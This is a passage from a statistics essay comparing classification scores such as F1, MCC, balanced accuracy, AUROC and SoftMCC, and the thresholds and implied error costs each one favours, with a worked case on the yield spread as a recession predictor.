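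$$F_\beta = \frac{TP}{TP + w\,FN + (1-w)\,FP}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}$$

With β = 2, each miss has four times the weight of a false alarm in the denominator, and Finley's score rises to 0.461. With β = 0.5, a miss has a quarter of the weight, and the score falls to 0.310, close to Finley's precision. Most users of F1 probably never consider other values of β, but Davig and Smalter Hall did and judged β = 1 adequate for business cycle data.

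Meteorologists often report the critical success index, TP/(TP+FP+FN), which computer scientists know as the Jaccard index. For Finley it is 28/123, or 0.228. It equals F1/(2 − F1), so it always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1, and there is little point in reporting both.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of events for which the forecaster said "yes" and the share of non-events for which the forecaster said "no".

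$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{FP+TN}\right), \qquad J = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}$$

The second formula is Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it gives the same information on a scale where zero means no skill. Peirce proposed it in 1884 in response to Finley. Meteorologists call it the Peirce or Kuipers score, and machine-learning researchers often call it "informedness". Finley's J is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, and the balanced accuracy is 0.761.

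Averaging the two shares gives events and non-events equal weight as groups. With 36 recession months and 384 others, each recession month therefore counts as much as 10.7 other months.

### MCC as a correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient comes from a 1975 study in which the biochemist B. W. Matthews compared predicted and observed structures of a protein. Statisticians already knew it as the phi coefficient. It is the ordinary correlation between calls and outcomes when "yes" and an event both count as 1, and "no" and a non-event both count as 0. In terms of the four counts,

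$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(FN+TN)(TP+FN)(FP+TN)}}$$

It runs from −1, when every call is wrong, to 1, when every call is right.

A more revealing formula uses the share of "yes" calls, q. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance here is the share of cases that were both called and events, minus the share there would be if calls and events were unrelated, which is πq. The first share is π × recall, and q is π × recall + (1−π) × false positive rate. Substituting both gives a covariance of π(1−π)J. The standard deviations are √(π(1−π)) for the outcomes and √(q(1−q)) for the calls, so

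$$\text{MCC} = J \times \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

MCC equals J when the forecaster calls the event exactly as often as it happens (q = π). For a rare event, MCC is lower than J if the forecaster calls it too often and higher if too seldom. Finley forecast a tornado on 3.6% of occasions, but one occurred on only 1.8%. The square root is therefore 0.72, and MCC is 0.523 × 0.72 = 0.377.

This also explains the opening table. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised J from 0.50 to 0.75 but also raised the share of "yes" calls from 10% to 40%, when 20% of the months were in recession. The square root therefore fell from 1.33 to 0.82, which more than cancelled the gain in J.

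### True negatives and swapping the classes

Balanced accuracy and MCC use all four cells of the confusion matrix, but F1 leaves out the true negatives. Baygin and colleagues illustrated this with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. As they raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000, F1 stayed at 0.900, while MCC rose from −0.100 to 0.899.

F1 ignores true negatives, which can help when their number is arbitrary. If Finley had added forecasts for districts where tornadoes never occur and said "no" every time, his MCC and balanced accuracy would have risen even though his original forecasts were the same, while his F1 would not have changed. The drawback is that F1 can't distinguish a forecaster with no correct "no" calls from one with thousands if their other counts are the same.

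Because F1 leaves out the true negatives, it also depends on which class is the "event". If we treat "no tornado" as the event, Finley's 2,680 true negatives become true positives and F1 rises from 0.371 to 0.983. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.761 and MCC at 0.377. An F1 score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which class is positive. For recessions, the rare class is the obvious choice, but some medical datasets label survivors as the positives.

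### Scores for constant and random calls

To judge whether an F1 of 0.2 is any good, we need to know what a forecaster without skill would get. For random calls, the table gives averages:

| Calls | F1 | F1 at a base rate of 8.6% | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 2π/(1+π) | 0.158 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Random, with a share q of "yes" | 2πq/(π+q) | 0.146 for q = 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

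The F1 of random calls rises with q. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets the highest expected F1 by always saying "yes". To maximize accuracy when the event is rare, the same forecaster should always say "no". The relevant no-skill value for F1 is therefore the score from always saying "yes", 2π/(1+π), not zero. It is 0.158 for the recession months of 1990–2024 and 0.667 for an event that happens half the time.

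Balanced accuracy has the simplest reference value, 0.5 for every forecaster whose calls are unrelated to the outcomes. MCC should be 0 for these forecasters, but the formula gives 0/0 for constant calls, because correlation is undefined when one variable never varies. Baygin and colleagues found that the Python library scikit-learn reports 0 for constant calls. That convention is reasonable, but it hides the difference between making random calls and never calling "yes". Some researchers also rescale MCC to (MCC+1)/2, so that random calls get 0.5, and a reader who doesn't notice the rescaling will think a worthless forecast is mediocre.

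All three scores can also be undefined when a sample contains no events. No month from 2010 to 2019 was in recession, so recall for that decade is 0/0, and balanced accuracy and MCC are undefined. F1 is zero if the forecaster raised any false alarms and undefined otherwise. It is therefore better to pool the counts across decades before computing a score than to average the decades' scores.

### The threshold at which each score is highest

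Suppose a forecaster has calibrated probabilities and wants the highest possible score. We can find the best threshold by working out when changing one more call from "no" to "yes", on a case with probability p, would raise the expected score.

For balanced accuracy, the change raises expected recall by p divided by the number of events and the expected false positive rate by 1−p divided by the number of non-events. The gain is larger than the loss if p/π > (1−p)/(1−π), which simplifies to p > π. The best threshold is therefore the base rate, π, so the forecaster should say "yes" whenever the event is more likely than usual.

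For F1, we can write the denominator 2TP+FP+FN as the number of "yes" calls plus the number of events. One more "yes" call adds 1 to this denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. A fraction rises if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so F1 rises if 2p > F1. The forecaster should keep adding calls until p falls to half the F1 reached so far:

$$t_{F_1} = \frac{\text{best attainable } F_1}{2}$$

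Lipton and colleagues proved that the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above one half. By the same reasoning, the threshold that maximizes $F_\beta$ is the best achievable $F_\beta$ divided by (1+β²), which can exceed one half if β is below 1.

The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the other cases in the sample. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 10% should be a "yes" if it has the highest probability in its batch. If all the other cases have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3, so the same case should be a "no". A recession forecaster who maximised F1 might therefore make different calls at the same 10% probability, depending on which decades were in the sample.

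Davig and Smalter Hall's 50% cut-off is therefore too high to maximise F1 if the probabilities are calibrated and the forecasts imperfect. At long horizons, a logistic regression they tested missed some recessions entirely because its probabilities never reached 50%. Its F1 was generally lower than that of the model they favoured, but part of the gap may come from the threshold. They also reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

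MCC has no threshold that we can fix in advance either. Setting the derivative of the correlation formula to zero gives a condition that the best threshold must satisfy:

$$t_{\text{MCC}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{FN}{FN+TN}\right)$$

This threshold is halfway between the share of "yes" calls followed by an event (the precision) and the share of "no" calls followed by one. Both shares depend on the threshold, so the forecaster has to search for it. When events are rare, the second share is usually small, so the threshold is a little over half the precision.

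A simulation by Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, is consistent with this. They drew 3,000 events and 7,000 non-events from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions and estimated each case's probability of being an event. MCC was highest at a threshold of 0.436, where 77.3% of "yes" calls and 10.1% of "no" calls were events. The midpoint of those two percentages is 43.7%.

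### The implied price of a miss

The cost rule turns relative costs into a threshold, and we can also use it in reverse. If someone uses threshold t on calibrated probabilities, their calls are the best ones for a person who considers a miss as bad as

$$\frac{1-t}{t}$$

false alarms. Choosing a threshold to maximise a score therefore means accepting that score's price for a miss, whether or not anyone intended it.

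Balanced accuracy and F1 can weigh misses against false alarms very differently. For forecasts of whether a recession will start within twelve months, Lahiri and Yang's daily data had a base rate of 13.3%. At that rate, maximising balanced accuracy treats a miss as being as bad as 6.5 false alarms. If the best attainable F1 is 0.61, maximising F1 means using a threshold of 30.5%, which treats a miss as being only as bad as 2.3 false alarms. A central bank that considers a missed recession six times as bad as a false alarm would get roughly suitable calls from balanced accuracy, but too few warnings from F1.

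Each score also implies a price for small changes to an existing set of calls. For Finley's table, the prices are:

| Score | Finley's score | Corresponding threshold | False alarms equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.371 | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| MCC | 0.377 | 14.4% | 5.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 1.8% | 54 |

Finley could have added 50 false alarms to catch one more tornado and still raised his balanced accuracy. The break-even number is 54 false alarms because there were 54 non-events for each tornado, and it doesn't depend on how bad a missed tornado is. This trade might be right for tornadoes, if a warning sends people to the cellar for an hour and a miss kills people, but it would be absurd for many other events with the same base rate.

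In balanced accuracy, the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed event depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster in a sample. Under F1 and MCC, it also depends on how good the forecaster is. A missed event counts as much as 5.7 false alarms for a forecaster whose best F1 is 0.3, but only 1.2 for one whose best F1 is 0.9. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decisions, in which the threshold depends only on how harmful each of the two errors is. Comparing a weak forecaster with a strong one by their best F1 therefore gives the same mistake a different weight for each.

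*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a more general version of this translation, which starts with a reward for each cell of the confusion matrix and reduces each score to a single break-even ratio between the resources invested and the value gained.

Holzmann and Klar repeated their simulation with rarer events. The distributions stayed the same, so the events were as easy to recognise as before. In the table, the prices and the thresholds for balanced accuracy follow from the formulas above:

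| Base rate | Best threshold for balanced accuracy | Price of a miss | Best threshold for MCC | Price of a miss | Recall at the MCC threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.3 | 42.6% | 1.3 | 77% |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 35.8% | 1.8 | 58% |
| 5% | 5% | 19 | 26.7% | 2.7 | 51% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 39 | 24.2% | 3.1 | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 16.6% | 5.0 | 32% |

Maximising MCC means missing a larger share of events as they become rarer. Holzmann and Klar found the same for the F-beta scores, and they regard this as a lack of robustness. At the balanced-accuracy threshold, recall would be 84% in every row, but at a base rate of 1% about 95% of the "yes" calls would be wrong. Holzmann and Klar don't consider that ideal either, and they propose an adjusted MCC with a tuning parameter that moves it gradually towards J.

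Whether falling recall is a fault depends on where the base rate comes from. Holzmann and Klar are partly concerned with datasets in which events are rare only because non-events are cheaper to collect, and it would be odd for that to affect the calls. But the base rate of recessions doesn't depend on how the data were collected. Someone who keeps weighing misses against false alarms in the same way should also keep the same threshold, and would then miss a larger share of events as they become rarer. With a fixed threshold of 42.6%, recall in this simulation would fall from 77% to about 13%, so maximising MCC already compensates for much of the drop.

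A test by Baygin and colleagues shows how expensive the wrong implied price can be. A miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, and the base rate was 10%. They chose thresholds on one set of 2,000 cases and applied them to another:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.78 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Customary one half | 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.695 | 414.0 |
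| Highest J | 0.415 | 0.89 | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 0.92 | 0.591 | 279.5 |

The threshold with the highest F1 had the highest cost, and cost fell as F1 fell. The scores in this test can't have been calibrated probabilities, because then the F1 threshold would have been about 0.37 and the J threshold about 0.10. The formulas above don't apply to uncalibrated scores, so a forecaster has to find the best threshold by testing candidates on past data.

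Researchers can set the threshold by cost and still report these scores. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of fraud and compliance risk, checks calibration and then derives a threshold from the costs of an unnecessary investigation and a missed fraud. Its primary scores are MCC, balanced accuracy and AUPRC. This is reasonable, but the cost-based threshold will usually not be the one with the highest MCC or balanced accuracy, so a model can score lower for making the calls its users want.

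*The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) proposes plotting MCC against F1 at every threshold and choosing the point closest to a perfect score on both. This avoids the arbitrary 50% cut-off, but makes it even harder to work out how much weight the chosen threshold gives to misses relative to false alarms.

### Should MCC be the standard score?

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) proposed MCC as the standard score for yes-or-no classification in every scientific field. Before discussing AUROC, they repeated their 2020 argument that MCC is more informative than F1 and accuracy.

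They mainly argue that a high MCC guarantees high recall, high precision, a high share of non-events called "no", and a high share of "no" calls that were right. A high F1 guarantees only high recall and precision. A high AUROC may guarantee only that either recall or the share of non-events called "no" is high, and it gives no information about precision.

The guarantee follows from another way of writing MCC:

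$$\text{MCC}^2 = J \times \left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}-\frac{FN}{FN+TN}\right)$$

for forecasters who do better than chance. Neither factor can exceed 1, so an MCC of 0.9 means that both are at least 0.81, and hence that all four shares are at least 0.81. The guarantee is much weaker at the values that forecasters of rare events usually get. An MCC of 0.4 guarantees only that each factor is at least 0.16.

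They object that F1 can be inflated, especially when positives are the majority. This is correct, since always saying "yes" gives an F1 of 0.947 if the event happens 90% of the time. The problem matters much less for rare events, where the same strategy scores close to zero.

Against AUROC, Chicco and Jurman offer three medical examples. They trained the same kind of model on the records of patients with hepatitis C, chronic kidney disease and liver cancer, repeated each test 100 times with different random splits, and made calls at a threshold of 0.5:

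| Patients | AUROC | MCC | What was poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 0.781 | 0.135 | Precision was almost zero |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.875 | 0.128 | Few non-events classified correctly |
| Liver cancer | 0.657 | 0.144 | "No" calls almost always wrong |

The AUROC of 0.875 alone does make the kidney model's calls look better than they were, but the low MCC doesn't show that the ranking was bad. At a threshold of 0.5, the model predicted "yes" for too many non-events, and a higher threshold might have helped. The hepatitis example is more convincing, because very low precision despite acceptable recall is typical of a rare event and often persists at other thresholds.

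The same ambiguity affects Chicco and Jurman's simulation of about 70,000 classification tasks. When AUROC was close to 1, MCC ranged from about 0.2 to 1, and they conclude that AUROC misses serious failures. But suppose a forecaster ranks all 36 recession months above the other 384, but gives only one of them a probability above 50%. AUROC is 1, and MCC at the customary 50% threshold is 0.16. Lowering the threshold would raise MCC to 1 without changing the forecasts. The low MCC correctly reflects bad calls, even though the forecasts behind them are excellent, as the AUROC correctly shows.

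Another of their objections seems weak. They object that AUROC counts the region where recall is below 0.5 and the false positive rate is above 0.5, because results there are so poor. That region is a quarter of the total area, and the curve of any forecaster who is better than chance at every threshold passes above all of it. The region therefore adds the same 0.25 to each of these forecasters' scores and can't change their order.

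AUROC suits a published probability, such as the New York Fed's, whose readers will each pick their own threshold, while MCC is more useful for a warning system with a fixed threshold. MCC treats events and non-events symmetrically, which is an advantage only if they matter equally to the user. Chicco and Jurman recommend it for that case and accept that F1 can be more appropriate when events matter most. They also acknowledge that MCC depends on the base rate, that it usually relies on an arbitrary threshold, and that a low value doesn't show what went wrong, so they suggest reporting the four underlying shares as well.

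### MCC without a threshold

One response to the threshold problem is to compute MCC from the probabilities directly. Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, studied a version that replaces the four counts with sums of probabilities. A recession month with a forecast of 30% adds 0.3 to the true positives and 0.7 to the false negatives. Putting these sums into the usual formula gives

$$\text{SoftMCC} = \frac{\text{covariance of probabilities and outcomes}}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

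where $\bar p$ is the average forecast probability. If every forecast is 0 or 1, this is ordinary MCC.

Canay proved that SoftMCC, which removes the threshold from MCC, equals the Brier skill score for perfectly calibrated probabilities in a whole population. The Brier skill score, which forecasters have used for decades, is the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of someone who always forecasts the base rate, π. With calibration, the average forecast is π and the covariance between forecasts and outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts, so SoftMCC is that variance divided by π(1−π). A calibrated forecaster's Brier score is π(1−π) minus the same variance, so the Brier skill score is the same ratio. Some miscalibrated forecasts also make the two scores equal, so equal scores don't prove calibration.

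Canay then tested whether SoftMCC is good at choosing between models. In each of 18 settings, mostly with base rates below 10%, seven scores each picked one of five models on validation data. Canay measured the MCC of the chosen model on new data, and repeated this with 12 different splits:

| Score used to pick the model | Average MCC on new data | Consistency of the model ranking (1 = identical in every split) |
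|---|---|---|
| F1 at its best threshold | 0.564 | 0.443 |
| AUPRC | 0.563 | 0.450 |
| MCC at its best threshold | 0.563 | 0.463 |
| Brier score | 0.561 | 0.520 |
| AUROC | 0.560 | 0.519 |
| SoftMCC | 0.558 | 0.659 |
| MCC at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.410 |

SoftMCC ranked the models most consistently, but the models chosen with it were no better. After Canay grouped related datasets, SoftMCC's advantage in consistency was statistically significant only against MCC at a threshold of 0.5. The differences in the second column are tiny, and a test across the 18 settings found no significant difference overall (p = 0.117). Still, MCC at the customary threshold of 0.5 had the lowest average, even though the goal was a high MCC. F1 and AUPRC, which Chicco and Jurman's proposal would make secondary, did at least as well as MCC at its best threshold.

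Unlike AUROC, SoftMCC changes if someone stretches or compresses the probabilities without changing their order, so it can't score a raw yield spread. Canay recommends it only for calibrated probabilities, and argues for "metric placement rather than metric replacement", that is, using each score for the decision it suits. For a system with a fixed threshold or known error costs, that would usually mean measuring the expected cost directly.

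## A worked case: the yield spread as a recession signal

The yield spread is a convenient test case for these scores because it has no built-in threshold. Its users have to pick a cut-off, and most pick zero. Lahiri and Yang scored the spread with both curves and several single-threshold measures, and they published the confusion matrices, so anyone can recompute the scores.

Economists have reason to expect the yield spread to help predict recessions. The three-month rate follows the central bank's current policy, while the ten-year rate also reflects what investors expect the central bank to do later. A ten-year rate below the three-month rate usually means investors expect rate cuts, and central banks tend to cut rates when the economy weakens.

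The data run from January 2, 1962 to November 30, 2021. The event is a recession starting in the next twelve months. Lahiri and Yang gave every month 22 days by interpolating missing values and averaging surplus ones, for a total of 15,818 days. Of these, 2,104 are positives, 263 for each of eight recessions, which gives a base rate of 13.3%.

AUROC is 0.913. AUPRC is 0.585, or 4.4 times the base rate.

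### Five thresholds

Lahiri and Yang published these counts for five thresholds, in percentage points:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048 | 604 | 1,056 | 13,110 |
| 0.15 | 1,237 | 853 | 867 | 12,861 |
| 0.50 | 1,677 | 1,980 | 427 | 11,734 |
| 0.91 | 1,939 | 3,425 | 165 | 10,289 |
| 2.91 | 2,104 | 11,612 | 0 | 2,102 |

The counts give these scores:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
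|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 63% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 6% | 59% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 14% | 46% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.91 | 92% | 25% | 36% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 2.91 | 100% | 85% | 15% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

F1 and MCC are higher at a threshold of 0 than at 0.91, but balanced accuracy is higher at 0.91. Accuracy is 89.5% at 0 and 77.3% at 0.91, compared with 86.7% for always forecasting "no".

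Between 0.15 and 0.50, F1 falls only from 0.590 to 0.582 and MCC only from 0.527 to 0.526. But the number of missed days halves, from 867 to 427, and false alarms more than double, from 853 to 1,980. A difference of 0.01 in F1 doesn't help in choosing between two such different warning systems.

It is more useful to ask how many extra false alarms each step up adds for every miss it avoids:

| Change in threshold | Misses avoided | False alarms added | False alarms per miss avoided |
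|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 189 | 249 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 to 0.50 | 440 | 1,127 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.91 | 262 | 1,445 | 5.5 |
| 0.91 to 2.91 | 165 | 8,187 | 50 |

A central bank that considers a miss six times as bad as a false alarm should choose 0.91 among these five thresholds, though it is only slightly better than 0.50. The bank's errors are equivalent to 4,415 false alarms at 0.91, 4,542 at 0.50 and 12,624 if it never warns. A firm that considers a miss three times as bad should choose 0.50, although F1, MCC and balanced accuracy are all highest at other thresholds.

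### The same false alarms as 25% and as 64%

At a threshold of 0.91, the spread gave a warning on 92% of the days that preceded a recession, with a false positive rate of 25%, but 64% of its warnings were wrong.

Both percentages describe the same 3,425 false alarms. Dividing them by the 13,714 non-events gives 25%, and dividing them by the 5,364 "yes" calls gives 64%. To get from one to the other, note that each correct warning comes with (1 − precision)/precision false ones, and that the number of correct warnings is recall times the number of events. Dividing the resulting number of false alarms by the number of non-events gives

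$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. At 0.91 there are 0.153 events per non-event, recall is 0.922 and precision is 0.361, so

$$\text{FPR} = 0.153 \times 0.922 \times \frac{0.639}{0.361} = 0.25$$

A precision of 36% means that a warning raised the chance of a recession starting within a year from 13.3% to 36%. Of the 10,454 days when the spread was above 0.91, only 165 (1.6%) were followed by a recession within a year. At this threshold, the spread was therefore much more reliable for ruling out a recession than for predicting one. Acting on its warnings would still have been better than ignoring them for anyone who considers a miss more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

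### Does ROC analysis overstate the signal?

Lahiri and Yang conclude that ROC analysis severely overstates how well the spread predicts recessions. They note that most warnings about AUROC concern much rarer events, and that forecasters often call events "rare" only if they happen at most 2.5% of the time. They believe the problem also arises for events that happen 10–15% of the time. Their main evidence is the difference between 25% and 64%, which they say measures how much ROC analysis could exaggerate the yield curve's value.

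To show the difference at every threshold, they plotted recall against one minus precision on the same axes as the ROC curve. The precision-recall curve looks much worse over nearly the whole range. However, this would happen with almost any forecaster. Rearranging the identity gives

$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{share of "yes" calls}}{\text{share of non-events}}$$

If a forecaster raises some false alarms but says "yes" on fewer days than there are non-events, the false positive rate is lower than the share of warnings that are wrong. For the spread, the two are equal only at a threshold of 2.91, which gives a "yes" on 87% of all days.

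Calling recessions at random on 34% of days, the same share as the spread at 0.91, would produce a false positive rate of 34% on average, and about 87% of the warnings would be wrong. The difference between those two figures is 53 percentage points, compared with 39 for the spread, even though random calls contain no information for ROC analysis to exaggerate. The size of the difference therefore can't measure the exaggeration.

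Comparing the AUROC of 0.913 with the AUPRC of 0.585 doesn't settle the question either, because a forecaster without skill gets 0.5 on the first and about 0.133 on the second. Lahiri and Yang themselves accept that the two curves contain the same information, citing Davis and Goadrich's proof. Neither curve can therefore be more optimistic than the other when the base rate is known.

People can read too much into these numbers. A reader who sees a false positive rate of 25% may think that three in four warnings came true, when only about one in three did. Lahiri and Yang are right that this matters to anyone who acts on a warning, and that precision directly measures the share of warnings that came true. But a reader who sees only that 64% of the warnings were wrong may conclude that the spread is nearly useless, and miss how rarely a recession followed when there was no warning.

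### The best threshold under each score

The five published matrices are only examples. Lahiri and Yang also searched all values of the spread for the threshold that maximises each score. The last column of the table uses the formulas from the previous section to work out how many false alarms each score counts as equal to one miss at its best threshold:

| Score | Best threshold | Recall | Precision | False alarms equal to one miss |
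|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_{0.5}$ | 0.03 | 52% | 63% | about 1 |
| F1 | 0.23 | 65% | 57% | 2.3 |
| MCC | 0.23 | 65% | 57% | 2.2 |
| $F_2$ | 0.91 | 92% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Balanced accuracy or J | 0.91 | 92% | 36% | 6.5 |

The customary cut-off of zero is close to the best threshold for $F_{0.5}$, which at this level of performance treats misses and false alarms as about equally bad. Waiting for the yield curve to invert is therefore a sensible rule for people who dislike both errors equally. Probably few people who worry about recessions would say they do, and at a threshold of zero the spread missed half of the days that preceded a recession.

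Lahiri and Yang found it interesting that $F_2$ and J have the same best threshold. One explanation, shown in the last column, is that both weight a miss as heavily as slightly more than six false alarms in these data. This match is a coincidence of the sample, since the base rate fixes only the figure for J.

A threshold of 0.91 gives a recall of 92%, but it also produces 2.55 "yes" days for each positive day. Lahiri and Yang call this an upward bias and argue that forecasters of rare events should accept such a bias deliberately. This is reasonable if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Because the signal is imperfect, a forecaster who wants only as many "yes" days as positive days has to use a threshold of about 0.15, and will miss roughly four positive days in ten.

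### Earlier samples and other horizons

Many economists have suspected that the spread lost its predictive power after the 1980s, for reasons such as financial innovation and unconventional monetary policy. To test this, Lahiri and Yang repeated the analysis on samples that all begin in 1962. The first five end twelve months before a recession begins, so that each adds one more recession to the one before:

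| Data up to | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Best threshold for J | Best for F1 | Best for MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1980 | 16.1% | 0.866 | 0.502 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| July 1989 | 14.4% | 0.897 | 0.600 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| March 2000 | 13.0% | 0.889 | 0.556 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| December 2006 | 13.3% | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| February 2019 | 12.2% | 0.909 | 0.565 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
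| November 2021 | 13.3% | 0.913 | 0.585 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Neither area shows a lasting decline, but the best threshold changed. For J, it jumped from 0.21 to 0.91 once the sample included the 1990 recession. The pair's earlier study, *ROC approach to forecasting recessions using daily yield spreads* (2022), had found that the best threshold had drifted upwards from zero since the early 1980s. They conclude that the spread predicts recessions as well as ever, as long as forecasters use the right threshold.

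Lahiri and Yang chose each threshold using the same days they used to score it. A forecaster in 1989 who had studied all the past data would have used a threshold of about 0.21 for the next recession, not 0.91. The samples also overlap, so the figures for 2021 still include the good results of the 1970s, which could hide weaker performance since then.

The thresholds for F1 and MCC also differ in two of the six samples, although Lahiri and Yang write that the two coincide in all six. With data up to December 2006, maximising F1 gives a threshold of 0.21 and a recall of 65%, while maximising MCC gives a threshold of 0.03 and a recall of 55%.

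The best threshold is also hard to determine because the scores change little around it. The threshold that maximizes $F_2$ is 0.91 with daily data, 0.65 with monthly data and 0.93 with quarterly data, while the highest $F_2$ stays between 0.70 and 0.72. With quarterly data up to 2006, thresholds of 0.27 and 0.93 give nearly the same $F_2$ (0.69 and 0.68), but recall is 76% at 0.27 and 92% at 0.93.

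The length of the window makes a bigger difference. The base rates for 6 and 18 months in this table follow from having eight recessions in 719 months:

| A recession starts within | Base rate | AUPRC | Best threshold for $F_2$ | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 7% | 0.379 | 0.37 | 76% | 25% |
| 12 months | 13.3% | 0.585 | 0.91 | 92% | 36% |
| 18 months | about 20% | 0.682 | 1.00 | 87% | 48% |

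AUPRC rises with the window, but so does the base rate, which is the score a forecaster without skill would get. The ratio of AUPRC to the base rate falls from more than 5 at 6 months to 3.4 at 18 months. Lahiri and Yang acknowledge that a wider window is an easier target.

At 6 months they did find a decline, with the highest $F_2$ falling from 0.72 with data up to 1989 to 0.54 with all the data. One possible reason is that the spread sometimes recovers before the recession begins. Stekler and Ye (2016), in *Evaluating a Leading Indicator*, cite earlier work in which the spread correctly signalled a recession but stopped signalling it just before it began, as happened in 1990.

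Some of the false alarms at 12 months are early warnings. The yield curve was flat or inverted in 2006, and a 2007 Federal Reserve Board paper used that year as an example of models based on the spread alone giving an alarmingly high probability of recession. The next recession began in January 2008, so every warning in 2006 counts as a false alarm at 12 months. Even so, a firm that had prepared in late 2006 for a recession would probably not have regretted it.

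### Why forecasters seemed to ignore the spread

Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, found that a simple model based only on the spread, using the data available at the time, predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than professional forecasters did. The forecasters apparently weren't using the spread, though they should have been if it is such a good signal. Economists call this the yield spread puzzle.

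The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks a panel of US economists every quarter for the probability that real GDP will fall. Lahiri, Monokroussos and Zhao (2012), in *The Yield Spread Puzzle and the Information Content of SPF Forecasts*, repeated the comparison for 1982–2011, with a quarter of falling GDP as the event. They reported J for both:

| Quarters ahead | J of the survey | J of the spread model |
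|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The forecasters did far better than the spread model for the current and next quarters, but the spread model did better three and four quarters ahead. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, found that the original result still held after they added the 2007–09 recession and made several other changes to the data. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended the analysis to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at the longer horizons.

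Lahiri and Yang attribute the puzzle to the spread's low precision. To catch about 90% of the days before a recession, a forecaster has to accept nearly two thirds of the warnings being wrong, which makes the spread unattractive despite its high AUROC.

Stekler and Ye had already suggested that false signals might be the reason. They used the spread to estimate the probability of a recession for each month from January 1960 to August 2013, re-estimating their model as new data arrived. With a 12-month horizon, AUROC was 0.81. At a threshold of 25%, the model correctly identified 58 of the 101 recession months and gave 88 false alarms, so its precision was 40%.

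They objected to grading individual months, however, because users want to know whether a recession is coming. They therefore also counted whole recessions and separate false signals:

| Threshold | Recessions predicted, out of 8 | False signals | Precision by signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 30% | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| 40% | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 60% |

At a threshold of 30%, the model predicted all eight recessions, but its recall by month was only 51%. The spread therefore looks much better at catching recessions when we count recessions instead of months. But its precision is still only about one half, so the false-signal explanation doesn't depend on counting days or months.

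Low precision can explain why a forecaster wouldn't announce a recession every time the spread falls. It explains the survey responses less convincingly, because the survey asks for probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a low spread raises the chance of a recession from 13% to 36% can report a higher probability without calling a recession, so ignoring the spread altogether would still be a mistake.

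But forecasters' mistake in overlooking the spread may have been small. The J of 0.67 at a threshold of 0.91 comes from choosing the threshold with hindsight and from using a twelve-month window. When Lahiri and colleagues used the spread model to predict individual quarters from past data, its J was never above 0.14. That is better than the survey's −0.01 four quarters ahead, but it is still a weak signal.

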